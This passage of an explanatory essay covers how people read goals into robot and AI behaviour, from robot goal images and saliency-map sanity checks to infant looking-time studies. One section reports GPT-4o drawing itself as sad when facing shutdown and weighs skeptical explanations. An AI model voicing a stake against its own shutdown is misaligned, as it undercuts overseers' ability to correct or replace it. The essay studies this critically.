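movements: *â*ₜ, …, *â*ₜ₊ₘ ~ P(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₘ | *s*ₜ, *l*, *ŝ*ₜ₊ₙ)

In the first line, the model generates a likely image *n* frames ahead, the goal image, from the present image and the instruction. In the second, it chooses movements based on all three. The model can learn the first step from ordinary videos of people handling things, which contain no motor commands. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenVLA, which goes straight from image and instruction to movement.

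The model produces the goal image before acting and then uses it as part of its input, as a language model does with its reasoning text. A person who sees the image can check whether the robot has picked out the right cup and whether it is heading for the sink or the bin, without understanding motor commands. But a single image does not show the route, so she cannot tell whether the robot's elbow will knock over a glass on the way.

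In the second formula, the movements depend on the camera image and the instruction as well as on the goal image, so the goal image could have little effect on them. A tester could check this by replacing the goal image and seeing whether the movements change, much as researchers insert mistakes into reasoning text to see whether the answer changes.

World action models extend the idea by predicting both the robot's movements and what the scene will look like. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several designs. Some predict a future image or video and then infer the movements from it, while others generate video and movements together. Designs that use prediction only to train the model, or that pass on internal features of the prediction, need not produce any picture for a person to inspect.

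The tutorial warns that an error in a predicted subgoal can carry over into the robot's movements. If a robot wrongly generates a picture of the cup on the edge of the sink and then puts the cup there, the picture shows a bad plan but accurately predicts the robot's action. A picture of the cup in the sink is more misleading if the robot's movements would drop the cup on the floor.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) presents a check for that kind of mismatch. A separate model estimates from the imagined video which movements would produce it, including when the gripper would open or close. Software then compares these with the robot's planned movements. A high score means that the video and the movements match, but the real cup may still slip.

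The robot has to act before anyone can check whether the prediction comes true. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, compared predicted scenes with what the robot's cameras then recorded. They converted the distance *d* between the two into a score, exp(−0.1 × *d*), which is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.90 at a distance of 1 and about 0.37 at a distance of 10. They measured the distance in the model's compressed representation of the images, where small differences between pixels matter less.

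In both models that Ruan and colleagues tested, successful runs generally scored higher than failed ones. A randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time for one model and 88% for the other. These figures overstate how well the measure works, because they cover only tasks in which successes had the higher average score. In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures scored higher because the robot had stalled and the model correctly predicted that almost nothing in the scene would move.

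The score still has some practical use. Ruan and colleagues had the models generate several possible futures and choose the one that agreed best with the rest. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another.

A predicted video can also show a robot succeeding when it would actually fail. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites tests in which plausible-looking predictions did not account for disturbances that would have made the robot fail. A person who watches the cup land in the sink in a predicted video therefore learns what the robot is trying to do, but not how likely it is to succeed.

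### Heat maps that look like explanations

Researchers often colour a photograph to show which parts of it mattered to a network's classification. The result is called a heat map or saliency map. In one simple method, software calculates how much the network's score for "bird" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The highlighted area often follows the outline of the bird, which makes it easy to believe that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

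In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A network with random weights can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explains how it recognised one should change. Maps from the simple method and from Grad-CAM did change. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were random.

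Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any photograph without using a trained network. Its pictures looked very similar to some of the heat maps, so the outline of a bird in a heat map may come from the photograph and reveal little about the network.

In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that maps of meaningless noise can easily pass the test, because they change completely each time. They also showed that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to keep influencing the output after the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map may change only partly. The test can expose a map that doesn't depend on the network, but it can't establish that a map is right, and it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

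Other researchers studied whether heat maps show people how a network will behave. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the maps they tested were ineffective at revealing that a network relied on a misleading clue, such as a blurred background, when the tester did not already know what to look for. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some widely used methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond to a changed input. The proof does not establish how often this happens, but it means that a user who wants to know whether the background matters should change it and run the network again.

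### Asking a model to draw itself

In April 2025, Daniel Tan and a co-author who writes as eggsyntax described on the forum LessWrong how OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to the prospect of being shut down. Sadness appeared in 2 of 12 text answers, 9 of 12 images of text and 11 of 12 comics. The gap between text answers and comics is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between the two kinds of image could be due to chance. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate for any format, and they cover only one model.

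Several explanations fit these counts. Training may have taught the model to deny feelings in text but affected its pictures less. The model may treat a request for a comic as a request for fiction, and a story about a machine facing shutdown is more dramatic if the machine minds. Or the pictures may reflect an internal state that its text does not express. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because none of the comparisons includes independent evidence of what was happening inside the model.

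The comic format may matter more than the switch to pictures, because comics usually build to a dramatic moment, whatever their subject. One way to test this is to ask for a comic script in plain text. If the scripts are as sad as the drawn comics, the sadness comes from the request for a comic, not the switch to images.

A model that handles both text and images may not express the same state in both. Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?*, tested a simpler kind of consistency between text and images in four open models. They had a model describe a photograph, generated a new image from the description, and used yes-or-no questions to check whether the new image kept the photograph's details. When the model Chameleon did both steps, 53.9% of the answers were right, compared with 59.0% when a different model,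 VILA-U, drew from Chameleon's descriptions.

Two of the four models, VILA-U and Seed-X, were notably self-consistent, and a more complicated test with edited images and captions found weak signs of self-consistency more generally. But the single models were not reliably more coherent than pairs of separate ones, which shows that using one network for words and pictures does not guarantee that the two will agree. Chung and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or ask any model about itself, so their results do not explain the sad comics.

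### Stock scenes

Image models also tend to draw the same few scenes for an abstract idea. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 28,000 images from four models. Each model made 50 images for each of 140 short prompts, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". A man in a suit at an office desk appeared in 62.8% of the pictures of a successful person. The most common scene for pleasure was a woman in swimwear on a beach, at 27.7%.

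To measure this narrowness, the researchers sorted the pictures into situations and calculated an effective number of situations:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If 40 of 50 pictures show office work and 10 show sport, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The effective number of situations is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5, because one situation dominates. An equal split would give 2.

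For the positive prompts, the models averaged 3.5 situations per value, compared with 15.2 in people's answers to an earlier survey across several cultures. For success, people mentioned athletic training and academic exams as well as careers, while the models mostly drew office work. The comparison is loose because the survey had many respondents, who listed situations in words rather than drawing one. Still, the models had 50 chances to vary each scene and often repeated it. Their pictures varied more in surface details, such as whether the person was a man or a woman, than in the situation shown.

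This weakens the argument that a model's self-portraits should be taken seriously because it draws much the same thing each time. Hundreds of pictures of men at desks would not show that the model itself wants to work in an office. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues did not study GPT-4o or pictures of AI systems, but a sad robot facing its off switch is a familiar scene from fiction, and a model could draw it 11 times out of 12 for that reason alone.

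In a stronger test, the experimenters would set the model's state themselves, as in concept injection. They could add a concept's activation pattern to a model that generates both text and images, then ask it to draw its current state without naming the concept. People who did not know which pattern was used would try to identify the concept from the picture. Repeating the request without an injection would show how much of the drawing was a stock scene. The experimenters would also need to ask for unrelated pictures during injection, since the pattern can push a model towards drawing the concept whatever the request.

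## How infants read actions as directed at goals

A person who watches a robot arm move towards a cup usually concludes that it is going to pick the cup up. Psychologists call this goal attribution, which means interpreting a movement as a way to reach some end. Infants start attributing goals in their first year, before they can talk and with almost no experience of machines, so experiments with them help to show what goal attribution depends on.

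### The looking-time test

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. When infants see the same event repeatedly, they look at it less and less, which is called habituation. If they then look longer at a changed event, researchers take this as a sign that the infants found it new or unexpected.

*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes the procedure. An infant sits on a parent's lap in a dark room, a little over a metre from a screen. An animation repeats until she looks away for more than two seconds, which ends the trial. Habituation is complete when her average looking time over the latest three trials falls below half her average over the first three. If she looks for 40, 30 and 20 seconds in the first three trials, an average of 30, the trials continue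 until three in a row average less than 15 seconds.

After a 30-second break, the infant sees different versions of the event, in an order that varies between infants. Her parent keeps their eyes shut to avoid influencing her, and the experimenter who records her looking does not know the order.

An infant may also look longer at an event because it differs from what she saw before or contains more movement. Good designs therefore make the unexpected event look more familiar than the expected one. They also include a control group that sees the same test events after a slightly different habituation event. If only the main group looks longer at one of the test events, the test events alone cannot explain the difference.

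### Reaching for one of two toys

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants of 6 and 9 months a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. She then swapped the toys. In one test the hand reached left and grasped the ball, and in the other it reached right and grasped the bear. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the ball, so they had linked the hand with the bear and not with the place. According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016), later studies that tracked infants' eyes in this set-up found that they look at the toy they expect the hand to take before the hand reaches it.

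The result does not show that infants understood the hand to be reaching *in order to* get the bear. Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that they may only have told two end states apart, a hand holding a bear and a hand holding a ball. He suggests testing whether we see an action as a means to an end by asking whether we would still expect it when the end does not require it. We expect someone who wants wine to pull the cork from a bottle, but not if the bottle is empty or all the glasses are already full. Woodward's experiment had no such case, because the hand could not get the toy without reaching for it.

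In 2000 Woodward and Jessica Sommerville varied whether an action was needed to get a toy. They showed 12-month-olds two transparent boxes with a different toy in each. A hand touched one box, opened it and took out the toy. After the researchers swapped the toys, infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the other box, which now held the original toy. For a control group, the toys lay in front of the boxes during habituation, so opening a box did not help the hand get a toy. These infants formed no expectation about which box the hand would touch.

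*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) summarises findings that infants of 5 to 10 months can infer the goal of a direct reach, but that only older infants and toddlers infer that someone opening a box wants the toy inside. Young infants' own behaviour has a similar limit. When a toy lies out of reach on a blanket, some fail to pull the blanket towards them even though they physically can.

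### A ball that jumps over a barrier

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by György Gergely and colleagues, applied the same test to shapes on a screen. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In one version, the small circle still jumped, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

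Infants looked longer at the old jump, even though it was the more familiar movement. Gergely writes in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that their interest did not recover at all when they saw the straight path, although it was new to them. They seem to have expected the small circle to reach the large one by the most efficient route, which was no longer the jump.

For the control group, the rectangle stood behind the small circle during habituation, so it was never in the way, but the small circle jumped anyway. These infants looked equally long at both tests. The small circle had moved in the same way for both groups, including signs of life such as starting to move without a push, but the groups differed in whether the jump was necessary. The signs of life therefore cannot have produced the expectation by themselves.

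Csibra, Gergely and colleagues found the effect at 9 months but not at 6 (*Goal attribution without agency cues*, 1999). Later studies with other displays and measures have found it in younger infants. In a study that Robson and Kuhlmeier cite, infants of 6 to 8 months watched an arm reach for an object. They looked longer when the arm moved other objects for no reason than when it snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Efficiency apparently mattered more to them than whether the movement was anatomically possible.

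The youngest infants to show a similar effect were 4 months old. In *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, Gredebäck and Melinder (2011) showed 12 infants films of one woman feeding another by placing a piece of banana on the back of the other woman's hand, from which she ate it. This made sense when a barrier blocked the way to her mouth, but not when the barrier stood elsewhere. The pupils of 10 of the 12 infants widened when feeding by hand was unnecessary, compared with 6 of 12 when it was necessary. Wider pupils suggest more focused attention. Pupils also respond to light, but the researchers argue that differences in brightness would have produced a different pattern. When the scene had no barrier, the infants reacted no differently to feeding by hand and by mouth. This is weak evidence that the effect appears at 4 months, because the study tested few infants and found a difference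 in only one of two comparisons.

### Action, constraints and goal

Gergely and Csibra think that infants interpret such events from the teleological stance, which relates an action to its end state and the physical constraints on it. From this stance, infants treat the end state as the goal if the action is an efficient way to reach it under those constraints. Jumping is an efficient way past the barrier in the main version of the jumping experiment, but it is not efficient in the control version, so infants who saw the control had no reason to treat reaching the large circle as the goal.

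Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, show that this stance doesn't require beliefs and desires by comparing two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to a state of the world after the crossing, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state of the chicken before it. Adults switch easily between the two kinds of explanation, but an infant needs only the first to predict what the jumping circle will do. She can use what she sees of the barrier and the large circle without attributing any knowledge of them to the small one.

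Csibra and Gergely think that children develop the second kind of explanation later, by extending the first. Children need it when someone acts on a false belief, such as by looking for a toy in a box after somebody else has taken it out. Looking in the box is not an efficient way to get the toy, but it makes sense given what the person believes.

If infants relate all three parts, they should be able to work out any one from the other two. In the jumping experiment, they know the goal, see that the barrier is gone, and predict a new action. *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003), by Csibra and colleagues, tested the other two inferences with 12-month-olds.

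To see whether infants could infer a goal, the researchers showed them an unfinished chase. A large ball followed a small one towards two barriers with a narrow gap between them. The small ball went through the gap, while the large one, too big to fit, went around the barriers. Both then left the screen, so the infants never saw the large ball catch the small one.

One group then saw the same scene with a gap wide enough for both balls. These infants looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it followed the small one through. A second group saw the part of the scene that had been out of view. The small ball stopped there, and the infants looked longer when the large ball went past than when it stopped beside the small one. Both groups thus behaved as if the large ball's goal was to catch the small one.

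The second group might simply have found it more interesting to see one ball pass another. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner, 2018) addresses this by controlling for the total amount of movement and including another group whose first event was not a chase. Csibra reports that Wagner and Susan Carey replicated the original result.

In the hidden-obstacle experiment, infants had to infer the constraint. A ball jumped on its way to another ball, but a screen covered the space beneath the jump. The researchers then removed the screen to reveal either an obstacle or nothing. Infants looked longer when there was nothing there. An empty space is physically possible, so they were probably surprised that the ball had jumped for no reason. Between 9 and 12 months, infants seem to develop the ability to infer a part of a scene that they can't see.

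### Efficient does not just mean short

In all these animations the most efficient route was also the shortest, so infants might simply have expected things to take the shortest path to where they are going. Gergely describes an experiment in which the shortest path took more effort than a longer one. Twelve-month-olds first watched a rectangle pass through the only gap in a wall to reach a circle. The gap was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through with visible effort. In the tests the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the direct line to the circle and a wide one further down. The animation lasted 7.5 seconds whichever gap the rectangle used. Infants looked longer when it squeezed through the narrow gap, so they had apparently expected it to take the longer but easier route.

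A control group had first seen a wall with its upper part missing. The rectangle could have gone around but squeezed through the narrow gap. In the tests, these infants looked longer at the detour instead. Gergely suggests that the infants may have learned that this rectangle always goes straight, or may have assumed that it had a good reason for squeezing through that they could not see. Both explanations are plausible, but the second makes the theory harder to test, since almost any odd movement could be efficient for a hidden reason.

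### Copying the goal and copying the movement

Imitation provides evidence that does not depend on looking times. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave forty 18-month-olds five unfamiliar toys, one at a time. One was a small dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Ten children first saw an adult pull it apart. Ten others saw the adult try three times and fail, a hand slipping off the end each time. The adult showed no frustration in words or facial expression. The remaining twenty saw the adult handle the toys in some other way or saw no demonstration.

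| What the children saw | Trials in which they did the intended act |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 38 of 50 |
| Three failed attempts | 40 of 50 |
| Other handling of the toys | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The children who had seen only failed attempts did what the adult had apparently been trying to do, instead of copying the slipping hand. They did so about as often as children who had seen the action completed, and not significantly more slowly. This suggests that they did not find the solution by trial and error.

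Twelve-month-olds fail at this task, although they can infer the goal of an unfinished chase. Csibra suspects the task is too hard for them because they have to disregard the outcome they saw and replace it with one they did not see. In the chase, they only have to fill in a missing ending.

Another experiment tested whether infants take the demonstrator's circumstances into account. It followed a 1988 study in which Meltzoff leaned forward and switched on a light box by touching it with his forehead. A week later, 67% of the 14-month-olds who had watched him did the same, and none of those who hadn't seen it did. This looks like plain copying, since using their hands would have been easier.

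Gergely and colleagues repeated the demonstration, but this time the demonstrator pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. For some infants she held it closed with both hands, and for others she laid her hands on the table in plain view. Later, 9 of 13 infants (69%) used their own heads if her hands had been free, compared with 3 of 14 (21%) if her hands had been occupied.

Gergely's explanation is that a person with full hands uses her head because she has to, so an infant who does not have to can ignore the head movement. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, she may know something the infant does not, so her odd method is worth trying. Every infant in both groups also touched the box by hand, and those who used their heads did so only after switching on the light by hand, so they did not need the head movement to get the effect.

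The two groups were small, and the difference did not appear in every later version of the experiment. Some researchers think the blanket distracted infants, or that infants copy movements their own bodies can easily make.

### What makes an infant look for a goal

A theory of how infants interpret actions also has to explain which movements they count as actions. In 1990 the psychologist David Premack proposed that infants see a goal in anything that appears to move by itself. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews experiments in which adults saw a single shape on a blank background as alive when it changed speed or direction without being touched, and more so when it also turned to face the direction it was moving. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel had shown in 1944 that moving triangles were enough to make people describe a social scene.

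An object does not have to appear self-propelled for infants to read its movement as directed at a goal. In an experiment from the 1999 study, a ball flew in from off screen, so infants could not see what had set it moving. It followed a smooth arc, like a thrown ball, and landed beside a target. The only sign of a goal was that the arc's height always matched the height of the barrier. Once the barrier was gone, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the earlier arc than at a straight path.

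Infants in the earlier study may have assumed that the ball started moving by itself. Biro and colleagues therefore showed 42 twelve-month-olds a ball that another ball visibly knocked into motion. These infants also looked longer at the unnecessary arc. The experiment had no control group to rule out a simple preference for watching arcs, but if the earlier study ruled that out, infants can attribute a goal even to a ball that they have seen something else launch.

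Self-propulsion can still matter when the behaviour is ambiguous. In a second experiment, 83 infants saw a ball roll straight to a target with nothing in the way, which could be either a purposeful approach or ordinary rolling. For half of them, the ball moved as soon as another ball hit it. For the others, it moved half a second after the hit, which made it look as if it had started by itself. In the tests, the ball jumped over a new barrier, bumped into the barrier, or hopped over empty space.

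The infants who had seen an immediate launch looked about equally long at all three events. This is surprising, because anyone who saw the ball as an ordinary object should expect it to hit the barrier. The infants who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the pointless hop than at the other two, but did not distinguish between jumping and bumping. Biro and colleagues suggest that the ball could have had either of two goals, to reach the target or to get away from the ball that had touched it. If its goal was only to get away, it had less reason to clear the barrier.

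They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. To support it, they took each infant's looking time for the hop and subtracted her looking time for the jump, then did the same with the bump. The two differences correlated strongly, at 0.83, which they take to mean that each infant accepted both goals rather than settling on one. But both differences include the same looking time for the hop, so they would correlate to some extent even if infants' reactions to the jump and the bump were unrelated.

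Infants seem to see a goal in behaviour that adjusts to its surroundings only when the behaviour is also efficient. In a control condition of the 1999 study, the ball's arc again rose and fell with the height of the rectangle, but the rectangle hung in the air and left the straight path open. Infants formed no expectation about what the ball would do next.

Movement alone can also leave it unclear which of two objects has a goal. When one disc chases another, the fleeing disc changes speed and direction unpredictably, which makes it look self-propelled. The pursuer moves steadily and predictably, but only the pursuer keeps adjusting its path to reach the other disc. A detector that relied on only one of these signs would pick the wrong disc or miss one of them.

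### Boxes, claws and robots

Woodward also tested her reaching task with a rod, a mechanical claw and a flat board in place of the hand. Infants aged 6 and 9 months did not look longer when these objects approached the new toy. One interpretation is that infants at first see goals only in familiar human actions such as grasping. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, call this the "narrow scope" view and contrast it with the view that infants respond to cues in the behaviour itself.

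Later studies mostly support the explanation based on behaviour. When a person dropped the back of her hand onto a toy, an unfamiliar and apparently useless action, infants did not treat the toy as her goal. But when the hand then moved the toy to another place, even 6-month-olds did so. The table shows the results for objects and a robot, as Biro and colleagues summarise them.

| What moved | Age | What it did | Did infants see a goal? |
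|---|---|---|---|
| Rod, claw or board | 6 and 9 months | Approached one of two toys | No |
| Wooden rod | 6 to 12 months | Moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy | Older infants did, but the youngest did so only if its approach also varied |
| Box | 5½ months | Moved by itself to one of two objects | Yes |
| Person or humanoid robot | 6½ months | Went around a barrier to reach an object | Yes |
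| Box | 6½ months | Went around a barrier, always in the same way | No |
| Box | 6 months | Went around a barrier, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right | Yes |

The last three rows suggest that looking human and behaving flexibly can substitute for each other. Infants saw a goal in the humanoid robot's detour, but they saw one in a box's detour only if the box had already reached the same place by different routes. The two boxes were tested in separate studies, so other differences may have contributed to the result.

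What an infant has seen a machine do before can also affect whether the infant attributes a goal to it. In two studies, infants who first had a chance to link a thing's appearance with purposeful behaviour could later attribute a goal to it from its appearance alone. Biro and colleagues think infants learn in this way that things that look like people or animals usually have goals. This saves time, because infants can take in an appearance at a glance but have to watch behaviour for a while.

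Infants' reactions also depend on whether there was another object to choose. After watching a box or a hand repeatedly approach the only object in view, infants do not look longer when it goes to a newly added object instead. Some researchers conclude that the infants saw no goal. Robson and Kuhlmeier are more cautious, because a direct reach for a lone object is hard to see as anything but purposeful. The infants may have understood that the hand was reaching for an object without thinking the reach was for that particular one. Similarly, a robot that fetches the only cup on a table gives an onlooker no reason to think it would choose the same cup from several.

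Meltzoff's second experiment is the clearest case of infants failing to read a machine's movements as directed at a goal. Thirty 18-month-olds watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell, and another thirty watched mechanical pincers slip off it in the same way. Of the children who watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened.

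Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. This is hard to reconcile with younger infants' reactions to boxes and balls. The pincers' behaviour may explain some of the discrepancy, since they repeated the same failure and never reached a goal. Meltzoff also did not show anyone the pincers succeeding, so the children may have been reluctant to copy a machine at all, whether or not they saw a goal in its movements. In another study that Biro and colleagues cite, 15-month-olds did complete the failed actions of a non-human agent that had a face, moved by itself and responded to what others did.

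### Pointing and looking

Some actions direct attention to something rather than bring about a result. When someone points at a car, her action is about the car, but she need not be trying to do anything to it. Csibra calls such actions referential and argues that infants at first interpret them separately from goal-directed actions.

| | Goal-directed action | Referential action |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Pulling a cork out of a bottle | Pointing at a car, or looking at it |
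| What it is about | A future state, such as an open bottle | Something in the present surroundings |
| What prompts the reading | Moving by itself, adjusting to circumstances | Eye contact, responding to the infant |
| What the infant does | Looks for an end that the action reaches efficiently | Follows the direction of the action |

Infants are sensitive to eye contact almost from birth. When 17 newborns one to five days old saw two faces side by side, 15 looked longer at the one looking straight at them. A few months later, when a face on a screen shifts its eyes to one side, infants' attention follows only if the face has looked at them first.

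An object can also establish contact with infants by responding to them. In a study by Susan Johnson and colleagues, 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a non-human object when it turned, if it had reacted to their movements and sounds. Ten-month-olds did the same with an obvious robot. It may matter whom the object responds to, since Beier and Carey (2013) found evidence that infants use different mechanisms when something responds to them and when they watch it respond to someone else.

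By 12 months, infants use an adult's gaze to work out what the adult's reaction refers to. If an adult looks at a toy and sounds pleased, infants later explore that toy for longer, even if they were busy with a different one at the time. Younger infants at first turn in the direction of someone's gaze without finding what the person is looking at, and at 9 months they may follow a pointing finger without connecting it to the object. Csibra therefore thinks that following gaze and pointing begins as an automatic response to movement after contact, and that understanding comes later.

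His evidence that the two readings are separate comes partly from studies of autistic people, who attributed goals to animated shapes much as others did but had difficulty with eye contact and gaze. He also found no convincing case in which infants of a year or less used one reading to inform the other. In one possible case, 12-month-olds saw a woman look happily at one of two objects, and then looked longer when she was shown holding the other. They may have expected her to pick up the first object. But she was also looking at the object in her hands, so they could have noticed only that her attention had moved.

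A machine can prompt either reading because both depend on what an observer sees. If an arm takes an efficient path around an obstacle to a cup, she can infer the goal even without a face or any added signal. If the obstacle is hidden from her, she may infer that it is there. If a robot responds to her and then turns its head, she will tend to look where the head is pointing.

A machine that appears to be looking at something or pursuing a goal may not be doing so. A robot may turn its head even though its camera is in its chest, and infants saw a ball as heading for a target when it was moving only because another ball had hit it. Adults can also combine the two interpretations, so that when a robot's head turns towards a cup, they expect its arm to go there next. Csibra believes that infants do not reliably make this prediction until their second year.

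## What the infant findings do and do not establish

Most of the infants in the reaching experiments could already reach for things themselves, so they may have used their own experience of reaching to understand other people's reaches. If people could recognize goals only through such experience, it would be hard to explain why they also see goals in machines that move quite differently. Researchers also disagree about whether infants attribute anything mental to the hand or the ball, and about how far to trust looking times.

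### Sticky mittens

Babies usually start to reach for objects and pick them up at 4 to 5 months. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave 3-month-olds a substitute for this experience to test whether it would teach them to recognize goals. The infants wore mittens covered in one side of Velcro and played with toys covered in the other, so any toy they batted at stuck to the mitten.

*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) describes a session in which each infant first played with a Velcro teddy bear and ball without mittens, which showed how well she could reach. She then wore the mittens for 200 seconds while an experimenter played with her. Half of the infants did this before Woodward's test and half did it afterwards. In the test, a hand reaches for one of two toys, and the toys then swap places. Only the infants who trained first looked longer when the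 hand then reached for the other toy.

Later studies found that watching someone else handle the toys does not have this effect, and neither does wearing mittens that don't stick. In another study, training made 4-month-olds' brain response to a reaching hand resemble the usual response at 6 months. *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions* cites such results as evidence that experience matters, and adds that infants' own skill at acting correlates with their tendency to see goals in what others do.

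It is doubtful that the mittens improve reaching. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found five independent studies that tested this, and three reported a benefit, though not always the same one. In one of the studies, trained infants went from reaching and grasping 12% of the time to 30%, while a comparison group went from 5% to 12%. The trained infants were therefore already reaching and grasping more than twice as often as the comparison group before the training began.

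The effect on how infants see other people's actions is more consistent. The review counts six independent samples that show it, although the infants in one had no training. If the mittens change how infants see a reach without making them better at reaching, practice is not an obvious explanation. Van den Berg and Gredebäck conclude that nobody yet knows how the training works.

*Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) argues that what infants learn from the mittens also fits the experience theory badly. They learn too little in some ways, since they see a goal only if the other person wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. But they also learn more than their training should teach them. After training without any barriers, they look longer when a hand keeps reaching in an arc after a barrier has gone.

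### Infants who have never picked anything up

Liu and colleagues suspected that the mittens help by making the effect of an action obvious. A baby cannot see what holds a ball up when a hand lifts it from above, but when a ball sticks to a mitten, touching it is enough to move it.

They therefore showed untrained 3-month-olds films in which touching had a visible effect. A person wearing a glove reached in an arc over a barrier and touched a ball, which lit up and made a soft sound. After the barrier was removed, the person either reached straight for the ball or repeated the arc. Infants looked at the arc for 15.4 seconds on average and at the straight reach for 12.4.

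A control group saw the same reaches with the barrier behind the ball, where it was never in the way. These infants looked slightly longer at the straight reach. In another version, the hand stopped 2 centimetres above the ball, which lit up half a second later, and infants looked about equally long at both reaches. The researchers repeated the comparison between touching and not touching in a preregistered study of 52 new infants and found the same pattern. When the hand simply picked up the ball, infants showed only a small difference if the hand was bare and no reliable difference if it wore a glove.

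The 152 infants were a month younger than those in the feeding study with the banana. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the infants might simply notice when an obstacle disappears from a hand's usual path, rather than judge efficiency. That would also explain why the control group reacted differently.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) attributes untrained 3-month-olds' failure on Woodward's test to an ambiguity in the test. When someone always reaches for the bear on the left, the goal could be the bear or the place. Older infants seem to assume that the goal is the toy, but 3-month-olds may not have learned this yet. The researchers therefore changed what happened before the test, so that a toy changed colour and a bell rang whenever the hand touched it. The table gives average looking times in the test.

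| What infants saw first | Hand goes to a different toy | Hand goes to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one toy in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Reaches for one toy in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Reaches for two toys in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| The same, but with new arm movements in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| Hand falls on one toy in two places | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

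(Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls to infants' homes.)

When the hand followed the toy, infants expected it to keep following the toy. When it kept returning to one place, whatever was there, they expected it to return there again, even if the arm had to move differently to reach it. In the last experiment, the actor looked away while the back of his hand dropped onto the toy, and infants formed no expectation. This result makes it unlikely that they had only been tracking which toy set off the bell. It does not show whether they relied on the actor's gaze, the controlled movement or the use of the palm, because all three changed together.

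### The pooled data

In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) reanalysed the looking times of 650 infants from 30 conditions in eight papers. None of the infants could yet reach, and some had worn sticky mittens. The strongest effects came from whether the action visibly changed something on contact and whether the events made its goal clear.

*Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing* gives the sizes of these effects, measured as changes in how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one. In tests with a barrier, a visible effect on contact added about 2.2 seconds to this difference, and mittens training added 1.8 seconds. In tests with two objects to choose from, clear evidence of the goal added 3.4 seconds. Training added 1.0 second, which could be due to chance.

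These estimates are less secure than one would expect from the number of infants. All 12 conditions with a barrier come from two papers that share an author. The estimate for a clear goal depends on only three of the other 18 conditions, with 60 infants. When Liu and Almeida used a model that allowed for similarities between experiments in the same paper, every estimate became compatible with no effect, although a statistical comparison favoured their simpler model. The pooled data do not include the original data from Sommerville and colleagues.

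Both sides can accept that training changes how 3-month-olds respond to some reaches, and that infants can respond to other reaches without training. Neither result shows that infants are born with this ability, because 3-month-olds have already spent three months watching people handle things. Infants may also use more than one process to track goals. *Goals and Targets* (Butterfill, 2021) treats it as a puzzle that infants' motor abilities seem to limit some of their goal tracking but not all of it. If infants can sometimes recognize the goal of an action they can't perform, it is less surprising that they also see goals in the movements of boxes and balls.

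### Goals or states of mind

An infant who expects a hand to reach for the bear may not understand that the person *wants* the bear. Csibra argues for the teleological account because it predicts the same looking times as an account in which infants attribute desires and knowledge to the person, as long as the attributed knowledge matches what the infant can see for herself. The tests then cannot distinguish the two accounts, and the teleological one assumes less.

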